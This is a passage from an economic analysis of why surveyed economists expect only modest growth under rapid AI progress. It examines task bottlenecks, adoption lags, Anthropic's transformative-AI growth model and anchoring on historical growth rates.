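This is an illustration, not an estimate of what respondents had in mind. It assumes that AI makes some tasks free and leaves the cost of the others unchanged, that all the freed workers and machines move to other tasks, and that AI doesn't speed up research. It also attributes the whole difference in GDP to AI and ignores the extra capital a richer economy would build. Including that capital would make the implied share smaller.

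The table adds Moll and Imas's example of an economy that doubles in 15 years, compared with one that grows by 2% a year.

| Gain in output | Share of costs freed, σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (rapid scenario against unconditional forecast, 2050) | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 40% (rapid against slow scenario, 2050) | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| 49% (doubling in 15 years against 2% annual growth) | 33% | 24% | 18% |

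These shares are small for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour. If AI and robots could do three-quarters of that work at no cost, half of all costs would disappear, and output would double at σ near zero and quadruple at σ = 0.5. Complementarity alone therefore can't explain a gain of only 25–40%, even with σ near zero, where bottlenecks are tightest.

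Several additional assumptions would close the gap. The first is that AI does half of the economy's work by value but costs half as much as the people it replaces. At σ near zero, unit cost then falls to 0.75 and output rises by a third. The scenario permits this because it requires only that AI cost no more than a professional's salary. A cost that high is harder to believe for 2050, after another twenty years of cheaper computing.

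Slow adoption has the same effect. If AI could do half of the economy's work for free but firms used it for only half of that, the gain would again be a third. For this to explain the forecast, an economist would have to expect firms to leave half of the possible savings unused some twenty years after the technology arrived. Idle workers could also keep the gain that small. With σ = 0.3 and nobody moving to the remaining tasks, free automation of tasks that make up half of all costs raises output by 35%, but the survey's participation forecasts are too high to fit this explanation.

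Comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one allows a less extreme reading. If AI frees 20% of costs by 2050 even after slow progress, then an economy 40% larger in the rapid scenario implies that AI frees about 43% of costs in that scenario. But this assumes that the slow scenario catches up considerably after 2030, which is doubtful given the economists' low growth forecasts for it.

Bottlenecks can explain the survey result, but only if they include slow adoption or expensive AI as well as tasks that AI can't do. An economist who accepted the robots in the scenario but expected few firms to buy them would arrive at the same figure as one who assumed, without saying so, that the robots would be worse, so we can't tell the two apart from the calculation.

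### The time it takes to adopt AI

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy. A firm has to find a use for a new system, connect it to existing records and equipment, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The firm may then have to reorganise jobs designed around people. A company that automates one step of a process often gains little until it changes the steps on either side.

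Replacing physical equipment adds another delay. If 5% of the remaining old equipment wears out each year and firms replace only what wears out, 60% is still in use after ten years and 36% after twenty. Firms will scrap equipment early when the savings are large enough, but building the replacements and the power stations to run them still takes time.

Annual growth depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose that freeing half of all costs eventually doubles output. With the same AI and the same bottlenecks, the doubling adds about 7.2% a year if spread over 10 years, 4.7% over 15, 2.8% over 25 and 1.7% over 40. At σ = 0.3, output would rise to about 2.7 times its original level. If that gain arrived within a decade and the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year, total growth would be roughly 12% a year, so a period of double-digit growth doesn't strictly require an explosion in research.

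Published estimates for less powerful AI also depend on adoption, though not only on that. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of GDP exposed to AI, the fraction of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate, the average cost saving and an adjusted labour share. Acemoglu's inputs give

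0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66%

in extra total factor productivity over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's give 6.8%, about ten times as much. They assume that firms can profitably automate 50% of exposed tasks instead of 23%, which accounts for a factor of about two. The largest difference is in exposure, at 60% of GDP instead of 20%.

Evidence from firms suggests that widespread use of AI has not yet raised productivity much. Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk by the economist Nicholas Bloom describes a survey of 6,000 executives in which about 70% of firms used AI, but the executives who used it averaged only an hour and a half a week. AI had had little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but the summary reports an expectation that it would double productivity growth over the next three.

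AI's small effect so far fits Moll and Imas's claim that capabilities can improve much faster than GDP. It also fits the possibility that AI never adds much, so we can't use it to estimate how long the lag will be. A few years of limited use are weak evidence about an economy with robots that can do most physical jobs.

### When AI can remove the bottlenecks

The best argument against relying too much on the bottleneck formula comes from the formula itself. With σ near zero, eliminating half of all costs doubles output, while eliminating 90% raises it tenfold. Automating each additional task adds more output as fewer tasks remain, so bottlenecks that severely limit gains early on can limit them far less near the end. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* accepts this but cautiously concludes that large gains have to wait until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. In the rapid scenario,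 AI can already do much of that work by 2030.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They found that critics often name a constraint without showing how much growth it would allow. They thought it plausible, but far from certain, that growth would accelerate about tenfold if AI could replace human labour across most tasks. Many of the survey explanations have the same problem they found in the objections, since someone who says that energy will be scarce hasn't shown whether scarcity would limit growth to 4% or 14%.

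The same disagreement appears in responses to the weak-links model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the divide to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the superforecaster Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of the model that the post discusses. One reason is that Bayesian Investor expects automation earlier than Jones considers, so two people who agree on σ can still expect very different growth.

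AI might also get around the remaining bottlenecks by automating research. It could design cheaper robots, find substitutes for scarce materials or improve itself until it could do the tasks it can't yet do. But research also consists of complementary tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the tasks people still perform can prevent explosive growth even when AI produces ideas as well as goods.

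*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI research. Tadepalli holds the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed, and asks whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. This requires AI to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and to get more work out of each chip. If AI takes on more tasks without using chips more efficiently, the fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people.

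For research, the ceiling set by the human tasks has the same form as the one for output in the clinic. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, researchers can accomplish at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times as much as they could alone. With Tadepalli's value of σ = 0.61, that is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. This is a loose limit once automation is nearly complete, provided that there is enough effective computing power to approach it.

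Tadepalli estimated the return on research effort for the two kinds of improvement, capability and efficiency. A return above 1 means that progress can sustain its own acceleration. The estimate was 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, which could be a further bottleneck.

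An explosion in AI software would not raise GDP much until it had effects outside the data centre. If adoption is slow because buildings, machines and laws take time to change, better software shortens the delay only as far as it speeds up those changes. It might speed them up a great deal, for instance if AI engineers designed factories that take less time to build, but builders would still have to get planning permission and wait just as long for concrete to set.

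Robots address the physical limits more directly. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour has kept a large share of income mainly because producing nearly everything has required people, and that fully functional robots would remove that need. Robots that could build more robots would also relieve the shortage of machines, although factories, energy and raw materials would still limit how quickly the number of robots could grow.

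Some economic models include these feedbacks and readily produce fast growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that GATE, a model built at the research organisation Epoch AI, generated AI-driven surges in growth more easily than they had expected. They argue for "moderate optimism" and much larger investment in AI.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The rewiring example is doubtful under the rapid scenario, since a robot that can fix the plumbing in any home could probably learn to replace the wiring. A kindergarten might keep its teacher even if a robot could do the job as well, because parents want a person there or the law requires one. But if work of this kind accounted for 10% of costs and everything else became free, output could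 still reach at least ten times its present level. An economist who accepts the robots but expects only 4–5% growth therefore has to argue mostly that the transition will be slow.

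## A growth model given a similar assumption

A formal model needs a number for every step between AI and GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by the start of 2030, and the economy is growing by about 15% a year. The economists in the 2026 survey forecast 3.3% under the rapid scenario. More than half of the gap arises because 15% is the final year's growth rate, while 3.3% is a five-year average. Much of the rest depends on how much work AI actually does, which the model's authors chose and the survey left open.

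The model comes from Anthropic, which sells AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes two of the authors, Anton Korinek and Peter McCrory, as Anthropic economists. Korinek's Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI* (2026) also lists a post at the University of Virginia. Charles Jones, known for the weak-links argument, is another author. An AI company may benefit if people expect AI to transform the economy, but the paper publishes its equations. Anyone can check what follows from its assumptions, so bias is more likely to enter through the choice of inputs.

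### From AI use to GDP

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI can affect tasks only in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of workers. Five inputs describe what AI does:

- *m* is the share of all work that AI can affect, weighted by pay.
- *d* is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
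- *a* is the productivity gain where they use it, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.8 means that productivity rises to e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times its old level.
- *ψ* is the share of AI's work that it does alone instead of helping a worker.
- *ρ* is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over.

In the extreme scenario, *m* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.6, so AI does 30% of all work, or 48% of cognitive work. Labour earns 60% of national income at the start, so TFP rises by roughly

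0.60 × *m* × *d* × *a* = 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14,

or about 15%. The exact solution is 13.4%.

TFP rises by the same amount whether AI helps workers or replaces them, but GDP doesn't. When AI replaces workers, machines take over their tasks, and firms add more machines to do them. The approximate gain in output per worker, in logs, is

*mda* + (1 − ρ)ψ*md* − (1 − σ)ψ*mda* − σ × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × Δ ln *r*.

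The first term is the direct productivity gain and the second is the gain from shifting work to machines. The third term subtracts something because tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5. The last subtracts more because firms compete for machines and drive up *r*, the cost of renting them. For the extreme scenario, the terms come to

0.24 + 0.27 − 0.11 − 0.06 = 0.34.

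The exact solution makes GDP about 43% higher than it would be without AI, provided everyone who loses a job finds another immediately.

The supply of capital determines how much its rental cost rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in that cost. They chose a fairly high number because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

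Innovation adds little because ideas get harder to find and research gains take decades to build up. The share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path, so a richer economy spends more on research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. AI's self-improvement is built into the assumed values of *a* and ψ rather than generated by the model's research sector.

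In the last step, cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to search for work elsewhere, and a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, closing half the gap to the market-clearing level each year. Firms therefore lay people off instead of keeping them at much lower pay. Unemployment cuts the GDP gain in the extreme scenario from about 43% to 32%.

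### The three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to their scenarios or present them as predictions. The table gives the main inputs and the results at the start of 2030. The five-year averages are calculated from the paper's GDP index.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
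| All work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share AI does alone (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the last twelve months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average growth, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
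| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the model, the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. Modest change from AI adds less than half a percentage point to that rate by 2030, while extreme change makes growth faster than in any American boom since the Second World War.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. That share has to increase about twentyfold in three and a half years in the extreme scenario, and ninefold in the substantial change scenario. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so the economic data available in 2026 can't rule any of them out.

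In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers also earn 11.5% less than they would without AI, while other workers earn 34% more because their labour has become scarce. Total labour income barely changes, and nearly all the extra GDP goes to the owners of capital.

### If capital or wages adjust differently

The authors reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about capital. If the capital stock grows by only 1% for each 1% rise in the rental cost, GDP is 21.3% higher than without AI, instead of 32.4%. If firms can get unlimited capital at an unchanged cost, GDP is 43.3% higher. Average wages vary more, from 9.2% lower in the first case to 30.1% higher in the second.

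Even with the tighter capital supply, growth averages about 6% a year in 2025–2029, nearly twice the economists' median under the rapid scenario. But this isn't a very severe test. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and the extreme scenario raises the capital stock 56% above what it would otherwise be. That means roughly $65 trillion of extra buildings and equipment by 2030, about twice the country's annual output. The tighter case still requires nearly $40 trillion. An economist who doubts that anyone could build so much in a few years has reason to forecast lower growth, even if AI is as capable as in the scenario.

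Changing how fast wages adjust affects GDP less. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42%, but few cognitive workers are unemployed and GDP is 36.6% higher. If wages take about seven years to close half the gap, cognitive unemployment reaches 24% and GDP is 29.2% higher.

Complementarity between tasks, the usual form of the bottleneck argument, has very little effect here. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti preferred, reduces the full-employment gain from about 43% to 42%. Bottlenecks matter more when AI makes some tasks almost free, but here it only about doubles productivity on less than a third of the work.

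### Different premises

The survey's rapid scenario, which includes robots, assumes more capable AI than the extreme scenario does. In the model, AI can affect about 80% of cognitive work and no physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

The model assumes that people will use AI for 60% of the work it could affect, that AI will do 90% of that work alone, and that productivity on that work will more than double. The survey left these judgments to each economist.

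The model's inputs also reach their final values at the start of 2030, nearly a year before the rapid scenario's capabilities have to exist. If the extreme path were delayed by a year, its five-year average growth would fall from 7.9% to about 5%.

The survey's closest measure to the model's *m* × *d* is the forecast share of work hours that are AI-assisted. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to predict the result of a future version of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which workers report how often and for how long they use AI. The economists' medians were as follows.

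| Scenario | Assisted hours, start of 2030 | Assisted hours, start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| Unconditional | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| Moderate | 12.9% | 44.7% |
| Rapid | 24.2% | 62.0% |

These figures can't be used directly as the model's input. They miss work that AI does alone, but they may count an hour as assisted when AI helped with only part of what the worker did. The model's 1.4% for mid-2026 is lower than the roughly 3% of hours the St. Louis study estimated for late 2024, so 24% of hours could be considerably less than 24% of work in the model's terms.

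### How much adoption could explain

Putting the economists' figure for assisted hours into the model still gives a rough idea of how much of the gap adoption could close. The calculation below uses the paper's exact formula for an economy with full employment and leaves out the small gain from faster research. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change to the extreme scenario | Growth |
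|---|---|
| None: growth in the last twelve months | 15.4% |
| Take the average for 2025–2029 | 7.9% |
| Assume displaced workers find jobs immediately | 9.6% |
| Use AI for 24.2% of work instead of 30% | 8.0% |
| Have AI only assist workers, never replace them | 5.2% |
| Raise productivity by 35% on that work, not 123% | 3.3% |

Averaging over five years removes 7.5 of the 12 percentage points between the two headline figures, so that part of the gap doesn't reflect a disagreement about economics or AI.

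Using AI for less work lowers growth by only 1.6 points, because the economists' 24% is not far below the extreme scenario's 30%. Having AI assist workers instead of replacing them lowers it by another 2.8. That could also reflect slow adoption, since regulation or customers' preferences may lead firms to keep people in jobs that AI could do alone. Adoption could therefore explain between 1.6 and 4.4 points, or about 25% to 70% of the 6.3-point gap between 9.6% and 3.3%. Making the changes in a different order would alter the individual amounts.

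The remaining 1.9 points depend on how much AI helps when people use it. The 35% gain comes from the modest scenario, and it gives results close to the economists' forecasts for every survey scenario.

| Scenario | Assisted hours, 2030 | Model's average growth | Economists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Unconditional | 10.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 12.9% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
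| Rapid | 24.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

So the economists' growth forecasts are broadly consistent with their forecasts of AI use, but only if the gain from AI is the same 35% in every scenario. An AI that outperforms every freelance programmer should save more time than one that can do half of their day-long jobs. With a 123% gain, growth under the rapid scenario would be 5.2%, even if AI never replaced anyone. An economist could defend the smaller gain by arguing that workers would spend most of the saved time checking AI's output. Without such an argument, the smaller gain looks like a sign of premise resistance or anchoring.

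The economists probably expected some automation. Under the rapid scenario, their median forecast for labour's share of income in the nonfarm business sector falls from 55.5% in 2025 to 52.0% in 2030. In the model, labour's share would barely change if AI only assisted workers. If AI also took over 5% of all work, with the same 35% gain, labour's share would fall by 3.7 percentage points, close to the economists' 3.5, and growth would average 4.3%. Their answers on AI use and labour's share therefore imply about one percentage point more growth than they forecast. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because labour's share can fall for other reasons and the medians come from separate questions.

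The model doesn't cover the late 2040s, so any calculation for those years has to extrapolate. If AI only assists workers and the share of work hours that are assisted rises steadily from 24% to 62% over twenty years, a constant 35% productivity gain adds 0.5 points a year to growth. If the gain rises to 123% by 2050, growth averages about 3.8%, near the economists' forecast of 3.5%. Slow adoption can therefore produce growth close to their forecast, but only if people are still working alongside AI on all of these tasks two decades after it surpassed them.

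Expected adoption doesn't explain the differences between groups of forecasters. Superforecasters expected AI to assist only 33% of work hours in 2050 under rapid progress, about half the economists' figure, yet they forecast slightly faster growth than the economists did. They may have expected AI to do more work alone, or they may not have connected the two answers.

### Asking for inputs instead of growth

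Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, with the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, but didn't ask for growth forecasts. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a worker who lost a job to AI would take to find one in a new occupation.

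The researchers converted the answers into model inputs. The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, which the researchers converted to a value of 0.44 for *m*. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of the work it could do and to save about a third of the time on suitable tasks. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

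The researchers then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% higher by 2030 than without AI and is growing by 5.3% a year. The middle half of the growth rates runs from 3% to 10%. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, about a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

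The median GDP gain implies average growth of about 3.7% for 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the general public directly for an unconditional forecast, the median was 2.4%. The surveys reached different people several months apart, and the 3.7% depends on the model, so the difference doesn't prove that direct questions produce forecasts that are too low. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people for both the inputs and a growth rate.

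Asking economists for the model's inputs as well as a growth forecast would help separate the three explanations for their modest forecasts. Suppose an economist forecasts 3.3% growth under the rapid scenario. If the economist rates AI's abilities well below what the scenario describes, they are probably resisting the premise. If they accept those abilities but expect little use of AI, the reason is slow adoption. If their inputs imply 8% growth, they either disagree with the model or stayed too close to historical growth when choosing the final number, and a follow-up question could show which.

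A direct growth question can't separate these cases, and neither can the model's GDP result, because *m* and *d* always enter as a product. If AI can do 80% of work and people use it for 30% of that work, the effect is the same as if it can do 40% and people use it for 60% of that. Only separate answers for *m* and *d* would show whether an economist doubted the technology or its adoption.

One problem with asking for inputs is that small biases multiply. Someone who sets *m*, *d* and *a* each a fifth too low gets only about half the productivity gain. Another is that the answers depend on the wording. AI's reach came out at 71% of knowledge work with the list of eight tasks, but when the researchers asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was 27% of working hours. Using 27% instead of 71% with the other median answers would reduce the GDP gain from about 11% to 4%,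 before allowing for unemployment.

Economists would also have to agree on a model, or at least explain how they would change it. This one leaves out financial crises, government responses and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who commented on a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The draft's readers included Acemoglu, Cunningham and Moll, but Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. In an input survey, economists could replace any assumption they rejected and see how much their growth forecast changed.

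## Historical growth rates as an anchor

Karger and colleagues raise anchoring as a possible reason for the modest growth forecasts. Every respondent saw the historical data, so the survey can't measure how much anchoring affected their answers. Evidence from other forecasts suggests that anchoring could lower growth forecasts under the rapid scenario by about half a percentage point, but is unlikely to turn an expectation of 10% into an answer of 3.5%.

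### What respondents saw

The GDP question included a graph of past growth, with each point showing the average annual rate over five years. The last point, dated 1 January 2025, was 2.4%. The instructions then explained how to annualise growth, using US growth of 2.5% and 2.9% in two recent years, which works out to 2.7% a year. Respondents therefore saw four growth rates between 2.4% and 2.9% before entering their own forecasts.

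Economists' unconditional growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were close to the latest historical values: 2.5% against 2.4% for GDP, 2.0% against 1.9% for labour productivity and 1.2% against 1.0% for TFP. Both anchoring on those values and careful forecasting could produce this result.

On other questions, respondents didn't just copy the number they were shown. The worked example for labour productivity came to −0.26% a year, but the economists forecast 2.0%. They also forecast values far from the starting one when they expected a trend to continue. By one estimate, AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2024, and the economists' median forecasts under the rapid scenario were 7.4% for 2030 and 15% for 2050. AI experts received the same historical data but forecast much faster growth for the late 2040s, so the data alone can't explain why the economists' growth forecast was lower.

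The respondents' own earlier answers could also have acted as an anchor. The question listed the unconditional forecast first and the rapid scenario last, so someone answering in order would have written something like 2.5%, 2.0% and 2.6% before reaching the rapid scenario. Removing the graph would leave this anchor in place. Researchers would have to ask some people only for the rapid-scenario forecast to remove it.

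The LEAP panel doesn't provide the missing comparison. Karger and colleagues don't say whether the panel's shorter questionnaire kept the graphs. Even if it left them out, most economists know roughly how fast the American economy grows, so they would have had the anchor anyway.

### How strongly a visible number pulls forecasts

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, so a 55-point difference on the wheel moved the estimates by 20 points, or 36% of that difference.

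Any effect the wheel had on estimates about Africa was an error, because the wheel carried no information about Africa. Anchoring on past growth is harder to detect because past growth does help predict future growth. *The Anchoring and Adjustment*, a paper on forecasts of American employment, cites earlier research showing that people rely more on an anchor when it is more salient, so a prominent graph of past growth could strengthen the anchoring.

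Professional forecasters seem to anchor too. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, examined forecasts of eight monthly economic releases, including retail sales and consumer prices, from the early 1990s to 2006. They suspected that forecasters stayed too close to the previous months' figures. In their model,

forecast = (1 − w) × unbiased expectation + w × recent value,

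where *w* is the weight on the anchor. Suppose retail sales were flat last month and a forecaster's information points to a rise of 1% this month. With *w* at 0.3, the forecast is 0.7%, and sales will on average beat it by 0.3 points. Forecasts above the recent value should therefore tend to be too low, and forecasts below it too high. Campbell and Sharpe tested for this pattern by comparing each forecast error with the gap between the forecast and the recent value. They found it across most of the releases, and the typical forecast gave the recent past about 30% too much weight.

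Bond traders apparently knew about the bias. Campbell and Sharpe measured how much Treasury yields moved between five minutes before each release and ten minutes after it. Yields reacted strongly to the unpredictable part of the surprise, but not to the part that anchoring made predictable. Traders could learn to correct these forecasts because new ones came out every month, but no such record exists for forecasts of growth under rapid AI progress.

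Researchers disagree about whether the test detects anchoring. According to *Irrationality or efficiency of macroeconomic survey forecasts?*, the test gives a misleading result because it ignores the wide range of other information that analysts use. The same analysts easily beat sophisticated statistical forecasts based on past values. *Predictable biases in macroeconomic forecasts and their impact across asset classes* finds anchoring in consensus forecasts of American data, along with signs that forecasters choose some of their numbers strategically. So 30% is a reasonable but unsettled figure to try on the survey.

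If economists gave the 2.4% on the graph a weight of *w*, their unbiased expectation would be

(forecast − w × 2.4) ÷ (1 − w).

The table applies this to the survey medians, using *w* = 0.3 and a much stronger bias of 0.5.

| Economists' forecast | As given | Corrected, w = 0.3 | Corrected, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
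| Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| High figure, rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.6% |

Anchoring barely affects the unconditional forecast, which is already close to the anchor, but it lowers the rapid-scenario forecast more, so it shrinks the growth response. With *w* at 0.3, the 1.0-point response for the late 2040s would have been 1.4 points without anchoring. An economist who really expected 10% growth would have to put a weight of about 86% on the graph to write down 3.5%.

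The weight on past growth could well be higher than 30% here, because someone imagining the 2040s after rapid AI progress has far less other information to go on than someone predicting next month's retail sales. But an 86% weight would leave little room for the economist's own view, which is hard to reconcile with the long explanations many respondents wrote.

An experiment could settle the matter by showing one group the usual graph, another a graph of the post-war boom, when growth averaged 4.06%, and a third no history at all. At a weight of 30%, replacing 2.4% with 4.06% would raise forecasts by about half a percentage point. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 90 economists in each group, more than the whole survey had, because the economists' rapid-scenario forecasts for 2025–2029 varied so much. LEAP's 706 members of the public would be enough for a first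 test, though people who don't already know the growth rate may rely on a graph more than economists do.

### The productivity boom of the late 1990s

American productivity growth has sped up and slowed down several times since the Second World War, so we can see how forecasters behave when the historical average stops being a good guide. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put trend labour productivity growth at about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again by the late 1990s. Economists now generally date the return to faster growth to the mid-1990s.

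Edge and colleagues collected the long-run estimates published at the time by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which covers mostly private economists. The last row of the table shows what a simple statistical rule would have given.

| Estimate published early in | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
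|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| CEA | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| SPF | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Statistical rule | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The CEA and the SPF forecasters took about five years to raise their estimates substantially, and the CBO took three or four. In 1997, with the boom already under way, all three estimates were at or slightly below their 1995 levels. That year the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, in line with the average of the previous 23 years. By 2001, the three estimates had risen by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

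Much of the delay came from bad data, although it looks like anchoring. In early 1997, official figures showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996. By 2001, statisticians had revised these to 1.0% and 2.5%. Edge and colleagues found no sign of an acceleration in the figures available through 1998. Part of the jump in 2000 also came from a change in how the government measured output, which led SPF forecasters to add about 0.2 points to their long-run growth estimates.

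Even accurate data would have justified only a gradual change. Productivity growth swings from year to year by about as much as the trend itself shifted, so one good year means little. The statistical rule, a Kalman filter, allows for this noise by moving the estimated trend only part of the way towards each new figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate).

If the old estimate is 1.3% and productivity then grows by 2.5%, the new estimate is about 1.4%. If growth stays at 2.5%, the rule takes nearly six years to close half the gap. Edge and colleagues took the 0.115 from an earlier study of how often the trend in GDP growth shifts. They note that such estimates are very uncertain and probably too high for forecasters working with unrevised data. By this standard, the forecasters of the 1990s were not unreasonably slow to adjust.

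Forecasters had been similarly slow to recognize an earlier slowdown. The CEA's estimate of trend productivity growth was 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, so it stayed too high for years after productivity growth had slowed. Forecasters who stay close to history will be late to notice a boom, but that doesn't mean they are generally pessimistic.

The rule uses only past productivity figures, yet it follows the professional forecasts closely, including the dip in 1997 and the jump in 2000. Forecasters in 1997 knew about personal computers and the internet, but their expectations for those technologies seem to have had little effect on their long-run forecasts until measured growth improved. Ten years of data are too few to prove that they reasoned this way. If they did, the habit would matter a great deal for forecasts that assume rapid AI progress, because nobody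 has growth figures from such a world. An economist who usually revises long-run estimates only when the data change may leave the estimate near the historical rate.

Forecasters in the 1990s had to work out from noisy data whether anything had changed. The survey's respondents were told to assume that AI had changed enormously and had to forecast only what would follow. The long delay in the 1990s is therefore better evidence about unconditional forecasts than about how growth forecasts respond to assumed AI progress.

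The next table compares the economists' responses with the acceleration during the boom, in percentage points of annual growth, to show how large the responses are. The TFP figure for the 1990s is the estimate that Karger and colleagues cite for the information technology boom.

| | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the late 1990s | nearly 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Response to the rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
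| Response to the rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The economists expect rapid AI progress to raise labour productivity growth by about as much as the arrival of the internet age did. If history held their forecasts down, the graph's average may not have been the only anchor. An economist could get close to the median answer without looking at the graph, by adding a technology boom like that of the 1990s to the unconditional forecast. That comparison works only if AI that outperforms people at most tasks is similar enough to the internet.

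### When a long record is good evidence

The best defence of the economists' forecasts is that American output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers could each have seemed likely to raise that rate permanently. Growth may have stayed near 2% because the gains from older technologies run out, so a country needs a steady supply of new ones to maintain that rate. If so, AI may sustain growth rather than speed it up.

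A simple rule from probability theory gives a sense of how much this record is worth. If something has failed to happen on *n* occasions and we know nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens next time at

1 ÷ (n + 2).

If we count electricity, cars and computers as three occasions on which growth could have left its long-run path but didn't, the estimated chance that the next major technology will break the pattern is 20%. If we count fifteen decades instead, the estimated chance of a break in the next decade is about 6%. The record therefore supports a central forecast near the historical rate, but how strong the evidence is against a break depends on the arbitrary choice of whether to count technologies or decades.

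The economists' answers are closer to the second count. Under the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 7% or more. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a break that would bring double-digit growth should have given that 10% chance to a growth rate above 10%, not to 7%. Neither count uses the scenario's description, which gives reasons to think AI would differ from earlier technologies.

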